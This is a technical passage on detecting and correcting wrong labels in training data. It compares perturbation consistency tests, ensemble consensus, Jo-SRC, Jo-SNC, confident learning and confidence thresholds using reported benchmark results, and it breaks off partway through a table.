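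A perturbation can be too strong even if a person still recognises the image. Kalita and Singh showed 360 perturbed images and 60 originals to a vision-language model, and it named the original class every time, but the network under test may be much less tolerant. In *iStructTab* (2026), a skin-lesion classifier was right on 85.17% of test images. It was then given five views of each image, made with mirroring, rotations of up to 15°, small changes of brightness and contrast, and faint noise. None of these changes should alter a diagnosis, yet the prediction changed at least once for 42.04% of images, and a majority vote over the five views was right for only 68.95%. The classifier was wrong on fewer than 15% of the originals, so at least 27% of all images were classified correctly in their original form but incorrectly in at least one view.

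*Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) has a formula that shows what such failures cost. Take an ideal classifier trained on clean labels. The share of perturbed examples on which it disagrees with the given label is approximately

(noise rate) + (1 − noise rate) × (probability that the perturbation pushes an input across the class boundary).

With 20% label noise and a 10% chance that the perturbation moves an input across the boundary, the classifier disagrees with 28% of labels, and 8 of those 28 percentage points come from correct labels. If the chance of crossing is 2%, it disagrees with 21.6% of labels, and only 1.6 points come from correct ones. The formula does not account for perturbations that are too weak, because the ideal classifier has memorised nothing.

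One can estimate the crossing probability. A sensible way to set the strength is to perturb held-out images with trusted labels more and more strongly until accuracy on them starts to fall noticeably. Since the network has not memorised those images, the fall reflects only the loss of the true class. The strongest setting before the fall gives the best chance of moving an image away from the memorised point while discarding few correct labels.

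### Familiar views and new ones

Mirroring takes the least computation of any perturbation and is harmless for trucks. For digits and letters it violates the first requirement because it can change the correct label, as when a mirrored "b" becomes a "d". Mirroring and small crops are also standard in training, so a network may have memorised a wrong label for those views too, as Shon and colleagues found with crops. Stronger augmentation produces many more versions of each image. Blur, compression and other degradations are less common in training, which makes them useful for a late test, but they destroy information and are easy to overdo, especially on an image that was already blurred when the annotator saw it.

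For tests early in training, the evidence favours weak perturbations. In *Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Nishi, Ding and colleagues (2021) used separate views for judging labels and for training the network. Their weak views were crops and mirror images, and their strong ones added AutoAugment. They used DivideMix, which sorts examples by loss and replaces suspect labels with the network's own predictions. The table gives the best test accuracy under symmetric noise.

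| Views for judging | Views for training | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 90% noise | CIFAR-100, 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 96.27% | 36.05% | 30.33% |
| Strong | Strong | 96.47% | 81.77% | 38.85% |
| Weak | Strong | 96.33% | 91.88% | 41.20% |

At 20% noise, the choice of views hardly matters. At 90%, judging on weak views and training on strong ones gained 10 points on CIFAR-10 over using strong views for both. (The 36% in the first row is hard to interpret, because the original DivideMix also uses only weak views and reached 76%.) Nishi and colleagues also found that using strong augmentation from the first pass at 90% noise reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.9% to 35.3%. Too much augmentation at that stage raised the loss on correctly labelled images and lowered it on mislabelled ones, which narrowed the gap that the method depends on. *Reliable Label Correction is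 a Good Booster* (2022) goes further and judges labels on unaltered images or central crops, keeping strong augmentation for training.

This advice holds only for tests early in training, when the network has not yet memorised inputs that a perturbation would need to move away from, so a strong perturbation can only do harm. A late test still needs a perturbation that is new to the network, so one has to be kept out of training. For example, the network could be trained on crops and colour changes, with blur kept for the test.

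### How many views to draw

Each view requires one forward pass, meaning one run of the network without any learning. The six perturbations of Kalita and Singh need seven passes per image, including one for the original, and took 8 to 15 times as long as a single prediction. Testing 50,000 images once takes 350,000 forward passes, which is few compared with the ten million needed to train on them for 200 epochs, plus the work of updating the network. Repeating the test throughout training takes more computation. Even the single extra set of views in Nishi and colleagues' method doubles the number of forward passes.

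The benefit of extra views depends on how the filter combines them. Suppose the prediction differs from the given label on 5% of views of correctly labelled images and 55% of views of mislabelled ones, independently for each view.

| Rule for flagging a label | Correct labels flagged | Wrong labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The only view disagrees | 5% | 55% |
| Any of five views disagrees | 23% | 98% |
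| At least three of five disagree | 0.1% | 59% |

Predictions on real views of the same image tend to succeed or fail together, so the actual differences will be smaller. Mixing kinds of perturbation should help more than drawing five similar crops. Kalita and Singh ranked trained models by their average consistency. The ranking from one perturbation had a correlation of only 0.44 with the ranking from all six, compared with 0.68 for three perturbations and 0.88 for five. These rankings are of models, not labels, but they suggest that a score from a single perturbation depends a good deal on which perturbation is used.

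Averaging the predicted probabilities may also work better than counting disagreements. On networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, average confidence over mirrored and shifted views detected errors with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for confidence on the original image and 0.904 for the six-perturbation consistency score. A yes-or-no comparison is especially coarse with only two views. Sun and colleagues replaced it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the KL divergence, because late in training the predictions for different views converge and their top classes seldom differ.

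### Varying the network instead of the input

A filter can leave the input alone and change the network. If a wrong label depends on a few finely tuned parameters, disturbing the parameters should disturb the fit. Lee and Chung (2019), in *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus*, built a method on this idea called Learning with Ensemble Consensus. It trains on all examples for ten passes, then compares M versions of the network. If the noise rate is ε%, each version m selects the set S_m of the (100 − ε)% of examples with the smallest loss. Training continues only on the examples that all versions select:

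kept examples = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_M.

Lee and Chung tried three sources of variation: training M separate networks, running one network M times with dropout (which switches off random units), and comparing the current network with its state in the previous M − 1 passes. The last option adds little overhead because it only requires recording which examples had a small loss in each pass. With M = 5, final test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows.

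| Noise | One network, no variation | Separate networks | Dropout | Earlier passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 84.96% | 86.72% | 85.42% | 88.18% |
| Symmetric 60% | 73.99% | 79.61% | 76.73% | 80.38% |
| Class-dependent 20% | 85.02% | 86.90% | 85.44% | 88.86% |
| Class-dependent 40% | 78.84% | 84.01% | 80.74% | 86.36% |

The option that required the least computation performed best in every case. Requiring an example to qualify in every pass so far can be too strict. At 60% symmetric noise, this rule gave 71.63% accuracy, compared with about 80% for any M from 3 to 9. It permanently excludes examples that the network is slow to learn.

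The method did much worse when the wrong labels were plausible. Lee and Chung also mislabelled the 40% of CIFAR-10 images that were most ambiguous, giving each its most plausible wrong class. Even with M raised to 10, the variant that compares earlier passes reached 75.5%, slightly below co-teaching's 76.6%. It had led co-teaching by almost 7 points under 40% class-dependent noise. Plausible errors form a pattern, so each version of the network learns the same mistake.

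Counting predictions during training is a simpler use of the same idea. In *Consistency Aware Robust Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sarfraz, Zonooz and Arani (2025) recorded the share of training passes in which the network predicted each example's given label. They call this consistency, although it compares predictions with the label and not with each other. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, the share was close to 1 for correct labels from early in training. For wrong labels it started near 0 and rose to a median of 0.5 by the end, as the network memorised them. A wrong label memorised halfway through training ends with a share of about 0.5, so it can still be distinguished from a correct label even though the final network predicts both. The method is weaker for plausible errors, because the network memorised a cat labelled "dog" sooner than a cat labelled "automobile".

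Wei, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Filtering*, looked instead for *fluctuation events*, in which the network predicts the given label in one pass and a different class in a later one. Their filter drops any example with such an event in the last three passes. They wanted to keep difficult examples with correct labels. These may have a high loss, but their predictions tend to settle as the network improves, while predictions for mislabelled examples keep changing.

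Suppose an image of a truck is labeled "frog". The predictions "frog, truck, truck" would get it dropped, but "truck, truck, truck" would not, because the network never predicted "frog". The rule as stated by Wei, Sun and colleagues therefore keeps labels that the network consistently contradicts, so it needs a second check that compares the prediction with the given label. Agreement between views needs such a check for the same reason.

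### Paraphrases and prompts

Changing one word of a text can reverse its meaning, so text has no equivalent of a slight blur. The usual perturbations are to paraphrase the text or, for a language model that follows instructions, to change the *prompt* around it. For example, a film review could follow the question "Is this review positive?" or "Did the writer like the film?". Both questions have the same right answer, so a change in the model's answer suggests that its judgement depends on the wording.

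In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) used prompt variants to produce pseudo-labels without any given labels. They put each example into 4 to 15 prompts, depending on the dataset, and assigned a label only if more than half of the prompts led to the same answer. A label therefore requires eight matching answers with 15 prompts and three with four. If four prompts split evenly, the example gets no label and has no effect on training.

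A strict majority was easy to get. Across eleven datasets, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, gave a majority answer for 93.9% of validation examples, but those answers had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 59.5 out of 100. On a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, two random prompts led to the same answer 85% of the time, yet the average F1 score was 11.

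Hejabi and colleagues trained the model on its majority answers, which raised agreement by 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9 points on average. On the word-meaning task, agreement rose by 2 points while F1 fell by 1.5. Varying the prompt therefore requires a model that is already reasonably good at the task. The effect also spread to prompts held out of training, so a new prompt is not a fully independent test of a model trained for consistency.

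Paraphrases can be a harsher test. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studied guard models, which classify a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The paper measured how often six guard models gave at least one paraphrase of a response the opposite label from the original.

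| Verdict on the original | Responses with a reversed verdict, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe | 36–75% |
| Ambiguous | 24–83% |
| Confidently safe | 0.06–0.8% |

The unsafe figures include values of exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, so they may be based on few responses. If the pattern holds, using one of these models to filter out every inconsistent example would discard a large share of the confidently unsafe examples and almost none of the confidently safe ones.

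A paraphrase is a stronger perturbation the further it departs from ordinary style. When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote responses as legalese, pirate talk and other unusual styles, reversals among confidently safe responses rose from 0.25% to 6.5% for the larger LLaMA Guard model, and from 0.06% to 19% for the larger Granite Guardian model. Checking that a paraphrase keeps its meaning is harder than checking that a mirrored photograph still shows the same thing. Pinneri and Louizos had a language model write the paraphrases and then reject those that had changed the meaning. On a standard benchmark, slightly over 90% of the pairs that the model accepted as equivalent were equivalent, so some reversals may be correct responses to a changed meaning.

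Averaging over paraphrases worked less well than averaging over views of a photograph. Averaging cancels errors in different directions but not a bias that the scores share. When Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to match the average score of each set of paraphrases, verdicts became more stable, but accuracy fell by about 1%, apparently because the averages pushed scores towards "safe".

These studies show that wording affects language models' outputs, and that a model can answer consistently across wordings and still have poor accuracy. Neither study looked at wrong labels that a model had memorised, so they did not test whether paraphrasing a text shifts the prediction away from a memorised label as reliably as strong augmentation does for a photograph.

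## Deciding whether to keep, relabel or drop

A filter compares three labels for each example: the given label, the class the network predicts for the original input, and the class it predicts for the perturbed input. These can match or differ in five ways. The table gives the usual decision for each, at high and low confidence. Confidence counts as high only if both predictions pass a chosen threshold. Keeping an example "at reduced weight" means multiplying its loss by a number below 1 so that it influences training less.

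| Original view | Perturbed view | Confidence | Usual decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given label | Given label | High | Keep | No evidence against the label |
| Given label | Given label | Low | Keep | Probably a hard example |
| Another class | The same other class | High | Relabel | There is a stable alternative |
| Another class | The same other class | Low | Drop | Both the label and its replacement are doubtful |
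| Given label | Another class | High | Relabel if several more views agree, otherwise drop | Typical of a memorised wrong label |
| Given label | Another class | Low | Keep at reduced weight if the other class leads narrowly, otherwise drop | The perturbation may have hidden the true class |
| Another class | Given label | High | Keep at reduced weight | The views conflict, and one supports the label |
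| Another class | Given label | Low | Keep at reduced weight | As above, with weaker evidence |
| Another class | A third class | High | Drop | There is no stable alternative |
| Another class | A third class | Low | Drop | Typical of an open-set image |

Relabelling needs more evidence than dropping, because the new label can be wrong too. *Synergistic Network Learning and Label Correction for Noise-robust Image Classification* (2022) applies a similar rule to two networks instead of two views. When the predictions for an example differ strongly from its given label, it changes the label only if both networks predict the same class. Otherwise it keeps the given label, which under the table's rules would often be dropped.

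The hardest case is when the model's prediction matches the label on the original image but not on the perturbed one. Whether to drop these images depends on the noise rate. In the experiment by Shon and colleagues with about 18% wrong labels, about 3 correctly labelled images and 10 mislabelled ones out of every 100 fell into this group, so dropping them all makes sense. If only 2% of labels were wrong and predictions for each kind of image changed at the same rates as in that experiment, the group would contain about 4 correctly labelled images and 1 mislabelled one out of every 100, and dropping them all would mostly discard good examples.

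A person can settle some of these cases. *The Re-Label Method For Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) sends an example back to an annotator, with both labels, whenever the model's prediction differs from the human label. This needs annotators but no confidence threshold, so in a large dataset it may be practical only for the rows where the views conflict.

### The cost of each decision

A simple calculation shows where the threshold for dropping should be. Let q be the probability that the given label is right, and r the probability that the best alternative is right. Suppose a wrong label in the training set costs C and the loss of an example costs D. The expected costs are

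- keep: (1 − q) × C
- relabel: (1 − r) × C
- drop: D.

Using the more probable label minimizes expected harm, unless its probability is below 1 − D/C, where D is the harm from losing an example and C is the harm from a wrong label. Below that threshold, dropping the example is better. If a wrong label does as much harm as losing ten examples, the threshold is 0.9. Setting the threshold at 0.95 implies that a wrong label does as much harm as losing twenty.

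Few people know this ratio for their own dataset, and it differs between examples because losing a rare example does more harm than losing a common one. The calculation also needs accurate probabilities, but a network outputs only confidence scores, which can be far too high.

### Reusing examples with a high loss

The small-loss rule discards hard and mislabelled examples along with open-set images. In *Salvage Reusable Samples from Noisy Data for Robust Learning*, Sun, Hua and colleagues (2020) tried to recover the useful examples, using pictures from web searches for bird species, aircraft and cars. A search for a species of gull returns pictures of other gulls as well as distribution maps.

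Their method keeps the given label of every image whose loss is below the average for its batch, so it needs no estimate of the noise rate. For the others it measures certainty as the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities. With K classes,

V = √( (1/K) Σ_k p_k² − 1/K² ).

V is zero when all classes are equally likely and largest when one class has probability 1. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a V of 0.4, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.1. The method relabels an image if its certainty is at least the average for the high-loss images in its batch, and drops it otherwise.

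The new label is the class with the highest total probability over several previous passes, usually five, because a single prediction is less stable. The method does not separate hard images from mislabelled ones. If a hard image has the right label, the past predictions will often point to that label, so relabelling leaves it unchanged.

On 200 bird species, the steps had very different effects on test accuracy:

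| Steps included | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.3% |
| Drop all high-loss images | 69.7% |
| Bring back the certain ones with their given labels | 69.9% |
| Bring them back with new labels | 73.4% |

Recovering the images had almost no benefit until they were relabeled, which suggests that many of the given labels were wrong. However, the method uses a single view of each image, so it cannot detect when a small change to the image would change the prediction.

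### Jo-SRC step by step

Jo-SRC, by Yao and colleagues, draws two random views of each image in a batch, neither of which is the original image.

It starts with a score for how well the prediction on one view fits the given label. Let p be the predicted probabilities, and let y be the label written as probabilities, with 1 for the given class and 0 for the others. Their midpoint is m = (p + y)/2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of two KL divergences from that midpoint:

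JS(p, y) = ½ Σ_k p_k log₂(p_k/m_k) + ½ Σ_k y_k log₂(y_k/m_k).

With base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1, and the score is 1 − JS. Here is the calculation for two classes:

| | Given label has probability 0.8 | Given label has probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| p | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| y | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| m | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Divergence of p from m | 0.064 | 0.483 |
| Divergence of y from m | 0.152 | 0.737 |
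| JS | 0.108 | 0.610 |
| Score | 0.89 | 0.39 |

(Yao and colleagues first smooth the label, moving some of its probability to the other classes, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The values here are for an unsmoothed label.)

Without smoothing, the score and cross-entropy loss both depend only on the probability of the given label, so they rank examples identically and this step is another version of the small-loss rule. Unlike the loss, the score has a fixed range, which makes it easier to choose one threshold for the whole dataset. Co-teaching instead keeps the same share of every batch, even though some batches contain more wrong labels than others.

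Images that score above the threshold keep their labels. The rest go through the two-view test, which checks whether the most likely class is the same on both views. This gives three groups, each with its own training target.

| Group | Condition | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correct | Score above the threshold | The given label, smoothed |
| Judged mislabelled | Score too low, views agree | Probabilities from a slowly updated average of the network's past versions |
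| Judged open-set | Score too low, views disagree | Nearly equal probabilities for all classes |

In the CIFAR-100 experiments, smoothing leaves a kept label with a probability of only 0.4 in the target, and the other classes share the remaining 0.6. For the open-set group, Jo-SRC divides the averaged network's probabilities by ten and applies softmax. With 80 classes, even a class with probability 1 then gets a target of only 1.4%, compared with 1.25% if all classes were equal. Jo-SRC thus never drops an image entirely. For open-set images, it discards the label and trains the network to predict nearly equal probabilities for all classes.

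Another loss term pulls the two views' predictions together in the first two groups and pushes them apart in the open-set group. Pushing them apart can make a mistake permanent. If a hard picture of a truck is wrongly put in the open-set group, training makes its predictions less consistent, so it is more likely to be put there again.

The threshold rises as training proceeds. Over a warm-up of t_w passes it climbs from near zero to a starting value τ_c, and it then increases in a straight line to 0.95 at the last pass, t_max:

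τ(t) = τ_c × t/t_w, for t up to t_w

τ(t) = τ_c + (0.95 − τ_c) × (t − t_w)/(t_max − t_w), after that.

For example, with a warm-up of 10 passes out of 200 and a starting value of 0.75, the threshold is 0.375 after 5 passes, 0.75 after 10 and 0.85 after 105. If the labels are unsmoothed, an image needs a predicted probability of about 0.58 on its given label to score 0.75, and about 0.90 to score 0.95. During the warm-up, the network trains only on images that meet the threshold, so it does not use its early predictions as labels.

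On the version of CIFAR-100 with open-set images and nominal 20% symmetric noise, Yao and colleagues added the components one at a time:

| Training examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, with given labels | 29.4% |
| Judged correct only | 57.1% |
| Plus those judged mislabelled, with new labels | 61.3% |
| Plus those judged open-set | 63.1% |
| All three groups, with the consistency term | 65.8% |

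More than three quarters of the gain came from scoring examples against their given labels, before the two-view test was applied. The test determines whether suspect examples are kept, relabeled or dropped, but does little to find them.

### What neighbour consistency changes

Sun and colleagues' successor method, Jo-SNC, adds a second way for an image to keep its label. It looks up the image's ten nearest neighbours, the images that the network represents most similarly. If all ten have the same given label as the image and their average score passes the threshold, the image keeps its label even if its own score is low. This can help a hard but typical image of a truck keep its label when its neighbours are well-recognised trucks. It could also let a cluster of similar images keep a wrong label that they all share.

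The neighbour condition is hard to meet. If half of all labels are wrong at random, ten neighbours of the right class will all have correct labels only about one time in a thousand. Yet at nominal 50% noise, using this condition alone gave a test accuracy of 60.4%, close to the 60.9% from using the image's own score alone, perhaps because images that fail still contribute to training through their new labels. Using both conditions gave 62.7%.

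Jo-SNC also treats suspect images differently. For images it flags as mislabelled, the training target emphasises the five most likely classes instead of relying on the top one. For images it flags as open-set, the network learns only that the image does *not* belong to the class with the lowest predicted probability, which is nearly always true. Jo-SNC no longer pushes the two views of these images apart, and it compares views by the divergence between their predictions instead of by their top classes.

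| Dataset and noise | Jo-SRC | Jo-SNC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 58.2% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 51.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 23.8% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent 40% | 38.5% | 61.6% |
| With open-set images, symmetric 20% | 65.8% | 67.8% |
| With open-set images, symmetric 50% | 58.5% | 61.8% |
| With open-set images, symmetric 80% | 29.8% | 41.1% |
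| With open-set images, class-dependent 40% | 53.0% | 62.6% |
| Food-101N | 86.7% | 88.0% |

The gains are largest where Jo-SRC did worst and modest on real web images. Better decisions about labels probably don't explain all of the improvement. When Sun and colleagues trained without consistency terms at 50% noise, adding the suspect images with their new targets raised accuracy only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Adding the three consistency terms, which encourage similar predictions for an image's views and neighbours and similar internal representations of the same image, raised it to 62.9%.

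### Fixed, rising, per-class and smooth thresholds

The best-known fixed threshold comes from semi-supervised learning, where only a few examples have labels. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) predicts the class of an unlabeled image from a weakly altered view, which is only mirrored or shifted. If the confidence is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and the network learns to predict it for a strongly altered view of the same image. Otherwise the image has no effect on that training step. A label filter can discard the given labels of some examples and treat those examples the same way. FixMatch uses the strong view only for training and does not require the two views to agree before it accepts a pseudo-label.

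The fixed threshold accepts more pseudo-labels as the network becomes more confident, whereas the rising threshold in Jo-SRC is meant to accept fewer given labels over time. The two schedules are compatible because early in training, given labels that are right 80% of the time are more reliable than the network's predictions, so a filter should be lenient towards given labels and strict towards pseudo-labels. Later the network may be more reliable, until it starts to memorise.

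A single threshold treats all classes alike, even though networks are more confident about some than others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set one threshold per class. For class j it is the average probability of j among the examples labelled j:

t_j = (1/n_j) Σ p_j(x), summed over the n_j examples with given label j.

An example counts as a member of class j if its probability for j is at least t_j. If it qualifies for several classes, it counts as a member of the most probable one. The filter drops an example that counts as a member of a class other than its given one.

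Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs, and an image labelled "fox" has a probability of 0.9 for dog. It counts as a dog, so the filter drops it. With 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for fox, it would meet neither threshold, and the filter would keep it as a fox even though "dog" is the top prediction. The rule can also assign an image to a class other than the top prediction. If the network is overconfident about dogs, with a threshold of 0.9, and underconfident about wolves, with a threshold of 0.3, an image with 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for wolf counts as a wolf.

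The predictions must come from a network that was not trained on the example being checked. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang split the data into four parts and predicted the labels in each part with a network trained on the other three, so no network could have memorised the labels it was used to check. This is an alternative to perturbing the input, but it requires training four networks.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise, per-class thresholds gave a final test accuracy of 86.6–86.9%, depending on how the errors were distributed among the classes. Dropping every label that differed from the top prediction gave 83.2–84.2%, and no cleaning gave 57–61%. At 70% noise, no variant exceeded 42%. The method assumes that errors depend only on the class, which is often untrue of human errors.

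Instead of applying the thresholds to individual examples, one can use them to estimate how many labels are wrong in each class, then drop that many. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang tested two rankings for this. One is the probability of the given label. The other is its lead over another class, which Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, define as the *normalised margin*:

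margin = (probability of the given label) − (highest probability of any other class).

A margin of 0.1 means the given label is slightly more likely than any other class, and a margin of −0.8 means another class is far more likely. For the replacement label, Dang and colleagues use the most common label among the most similar examples in a small auxiliary dataset, instead of the network's own prediction.

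Jo-SNC's thresholds are per-class averages too, but it recalculates them after every pass and blends them with the previous values. At 50% symmetric noise this gave 62.7%, compared with 60.9% for one average over all classes and 59.9% for a preset schedule. Under 40% class-dependent noise the figures were 63.1%, 60.1% and 57.7%. The drawback of using an average as a threshold is that some examples always fall below it, even if every label in the class is right. Blending helps because the threshold lags behind as scores improve, which lets more examples pass.

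Any hard threshold treats confidences of 0.949 and 0.951 as completely different. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, replaced the cut with a smooth weight. If c is the confidence of a pseudo-label, and μ and σ² are running estimates of the mean and variance of confidence, the weight is

λ = exp(−(c − μ)² / (2σ²)) if c is below μ, and λ = 1 otherwise.

With μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, a confidence of 0.7 gives a weight of 0.61 and a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.01. The weights adjust during training because μ and σ do. (In their experiments, Chen and colleagues narrowed the curve further by dividing the estimated variance by four.)

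They also defined two measures for comparing such rules. *Quantity* is the average weight over all examples. *Quality* is the share of the total weight that belongs to correct pseudo-labels, which amounts to a weighted label precision. Here are five invented pseudo-labels, with the same μ and σ:

| Confidence | Pseudo-label | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.5 | Smooth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
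| 0.90 | Right | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | Right | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | Right | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
| **Quantity** | | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| **Quality** | | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, Chen and colleagues found that FixMatch's threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. FlexMatch, which lowers the threshold for classes that are harder to learn, used more of the correct ones, but about 16% of all the pseudo-labels it used were wrong.

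| Dataset | Labelled examples | Fixed (FixMatch) | Per class (FlexMatch) | Smooth (SoftMatch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 40 | 3.8% | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| STL-10 | 40 | 36.0% | 29.2% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 46.4% | 39.9% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 22.2% | 21.9% | 22.0% |

Per-class thresholds can make results worse, as they did on SVHN, where FlexMatch accepted too many wrong pseudo-labels early in training. The form of the threshold hardly matters with 10,000 labelled examples. A label filter usually keeps at least that many, so the form may matter less for filtering than in these comparisons, although some of the labels the filter keeps will be wrong.

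### Why an overconfident network misleads a threshold

All these rules assume that predictions with higher confidence are more likely to be right. A fixed threshold also assumes that the network is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.9. *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning* (2022) points out that methods with a threshold depend on calibration, and *CaliMatch* (2025) states in a lemma that the probability of accepting a wrong pseudo-label falls as calibration improves. With perfect calibration, at most 5% of the pseudo-labels accepted at a threshold of 0.95 are wrong.

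Memorisation removes that guarantee. Shon and colleagues measured a gap of 0.34 between confidence and accuracy. If the accepted predictions had the same gap, at least a third of them would be wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would hardly help, because nearly every prediction would still pass.

Training on pseudo-labels has a similar effect. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) found that it improves accuracy but worsens calibration, because the loss pushes confidence towards 1 even when the pseudo-label is wrong. For example, if the model predicts "frog" for a truck with confidence 0.96 and this passes the threshold, the training target becomes "frog" with probability 1. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results for Semi-Supervised 3D Medical Image* (2026), which studies outlining structures in medical scans, concludes that confidence alone cannot reveal such errors.

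Averaging predictions over views helps because the predictions for a memorised example tend to differ from view to view. The table gives invented probabilities for two trucks on four perturbed views.

| View | Truck labelled "frog": frog | Truck labelled "frog": truck | Truck labelled "truck": truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
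| 4 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| **Average** | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

For the mislabelled truck, confidence is at least 0.88 on every view but only 0.70 in the averaged prediction. Averaging lowers confidence when the views disagree on the top class, because the highest probability in the average is then less than the average of the views' highest probabilities. If all views have the same top class, the two are equal.

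A high threshold on the average probability can make a separate agreement test unnecessary. For the average over M views to reach 0.95, the model must give the class a probability of at least 1 − 0.05 × M on every view, which is 0.75 for five views. A filter with five views and a threshold of 0.95 therefore relabels an example only when all five predictions agree.

Prediction consistency doesn't help if the network makes the same confident mistake on every view. FixMatch's loss encourages this by training the network to give the strong view the same class as the weak one. MixMatch, an older method, averages its predictions on several weak views and then *sharpens* the average, which raises its confidence again. For a filter, it is better not to sharpen the average.

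### A complete filter

The following procedure applies the decision table to averaged predictions. Here f(x) stands for the network's probabilities for input x, and q[g] for the average probability of class g.

```
for each example with input x and given label g:
    a = most likely class in f(x)
    q = average of f(v) over M perturbed views v of x
    b = most likely class in q

    if a = g and b = g:                          keep g
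    else if b = g:                               keep g at weight w
    else if q[b] ≥ τ[b] and (a = b or a = g):    relabel as b
    else if a = g and q[b] − q[g] < δ:           keep g at weight w
    else:                                        drop g
```

Suppose the model still predicts "frog" for the original view of the truck labelled "frog". The average prediction gives "truck" 0.70, which is below the relabelling threshold of 0.95. If δ is 0.2, the lead of 0.42 is also too large for the filter to keep the label, so it drops it.

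The user has to choose the following settings.

| Setting | Possible starting point | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the test | Before memorisation, or after training with a new perturbation | Determines which rows of the decision table are common |
| Perturbation | The strongest that barely lowers accuracy on trusted held-out images | Too weak misses wrong labels, too strong rejects correct ones |
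| Number of views, M | 5 | More views make relabelling stricter at the same threshold |
| Relabelling threshold, τ | 0.95, or one value per class | A lower value relabels more examples, with more mistakes |
| Tolerated lead, δ | 0.2 | A higher value keeps more doubtful labels, which suits a low noise rate |
| Reduced weight, w | 0.5 | A lower value limits the harm from doubtful labels |
| Use of dropped examples | Remove them, train on the input without its label, or send them to an annotator | Determines how much information the filter discards |

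The values for δ and w are guesses, to be adjusted on examples with trusted labels. If the filter relabels early in training, timing needs the most care. In *Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels* (2019), a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise predicted the true class for 80% of the mislabelled images at around the fifteenth pass through the data. In practice, that moment can be roughly estimated without true labels from the spread of the network's predictions over repeated runs on the same images. The spread fell briefly, then rose as predictions switched from the true class to the wrong label, so the time to relabel is near its lowest point. A sample of about 1,000 images with known label errors can also be used to choose the time.

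## When the model's correction is also wrong

Evidence that a label is wrong does not show that the model's proposed replacement is right. If a picture labelled "frog" in a dataset with 100 classes is probably mislabelled, there are 99 other possible labels, and the model that picks one of them was trained on the same wrong labels.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, found that detecting a wrong label is easier than correcting it. Their method checks which of a network's parameters an example would change in further training, and flags the example if that pattern fits another class better. On networks that had memorised nearly all their wrong labels, 94–98% of the flagged labels were wrong. But the method proposed the true class for only 39–93% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset, with a median of 73%. Detection benchmarks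 can hide this gap. For example, the one by Pickler and colleagues assumes that someone replaces every flagged label with the right one.

### One score for two questions

Many methods train on a mixture of the given label and the pseudo-label:

target = λ × (given label) + (1 − λ) × (pseudo-label).

Here λ is the estimated probability that the given label is right, usually based on its loss. If λ is 0.1, the pseudo-label gets a weight of 0.9, however poor it is. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, worked out when a larger weight on the pseudo-label helps. Let q be the probability that the given label is right, r the probability that the pseudo-label is right, and a and b their weights. The ratio of right to wrong information in the target is

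(a × q + b × r) / (a × (1 − q) + b × (1 − r)).

Increasing b raises this ratio only if r is greater than q. With two classes, r equals 1 − q, so doubting one label justifies trusting the other. With more classes, r can be anywhere from 0 to 1 − q, and λ provides no information about its value within that range.

### Pseudo-labels that repeat the error

Fan and Li examined pseudo-labels on CIFAR-100N, which consists of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images with labels from crowd workers. About 40% of these labels are wrong. They grouped the images by a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the given label was to be right. The table covers the images that scored at least 0.65.

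| Result | Images counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-label repeats the wrong given label | Mislabelled images only | 99.7% |
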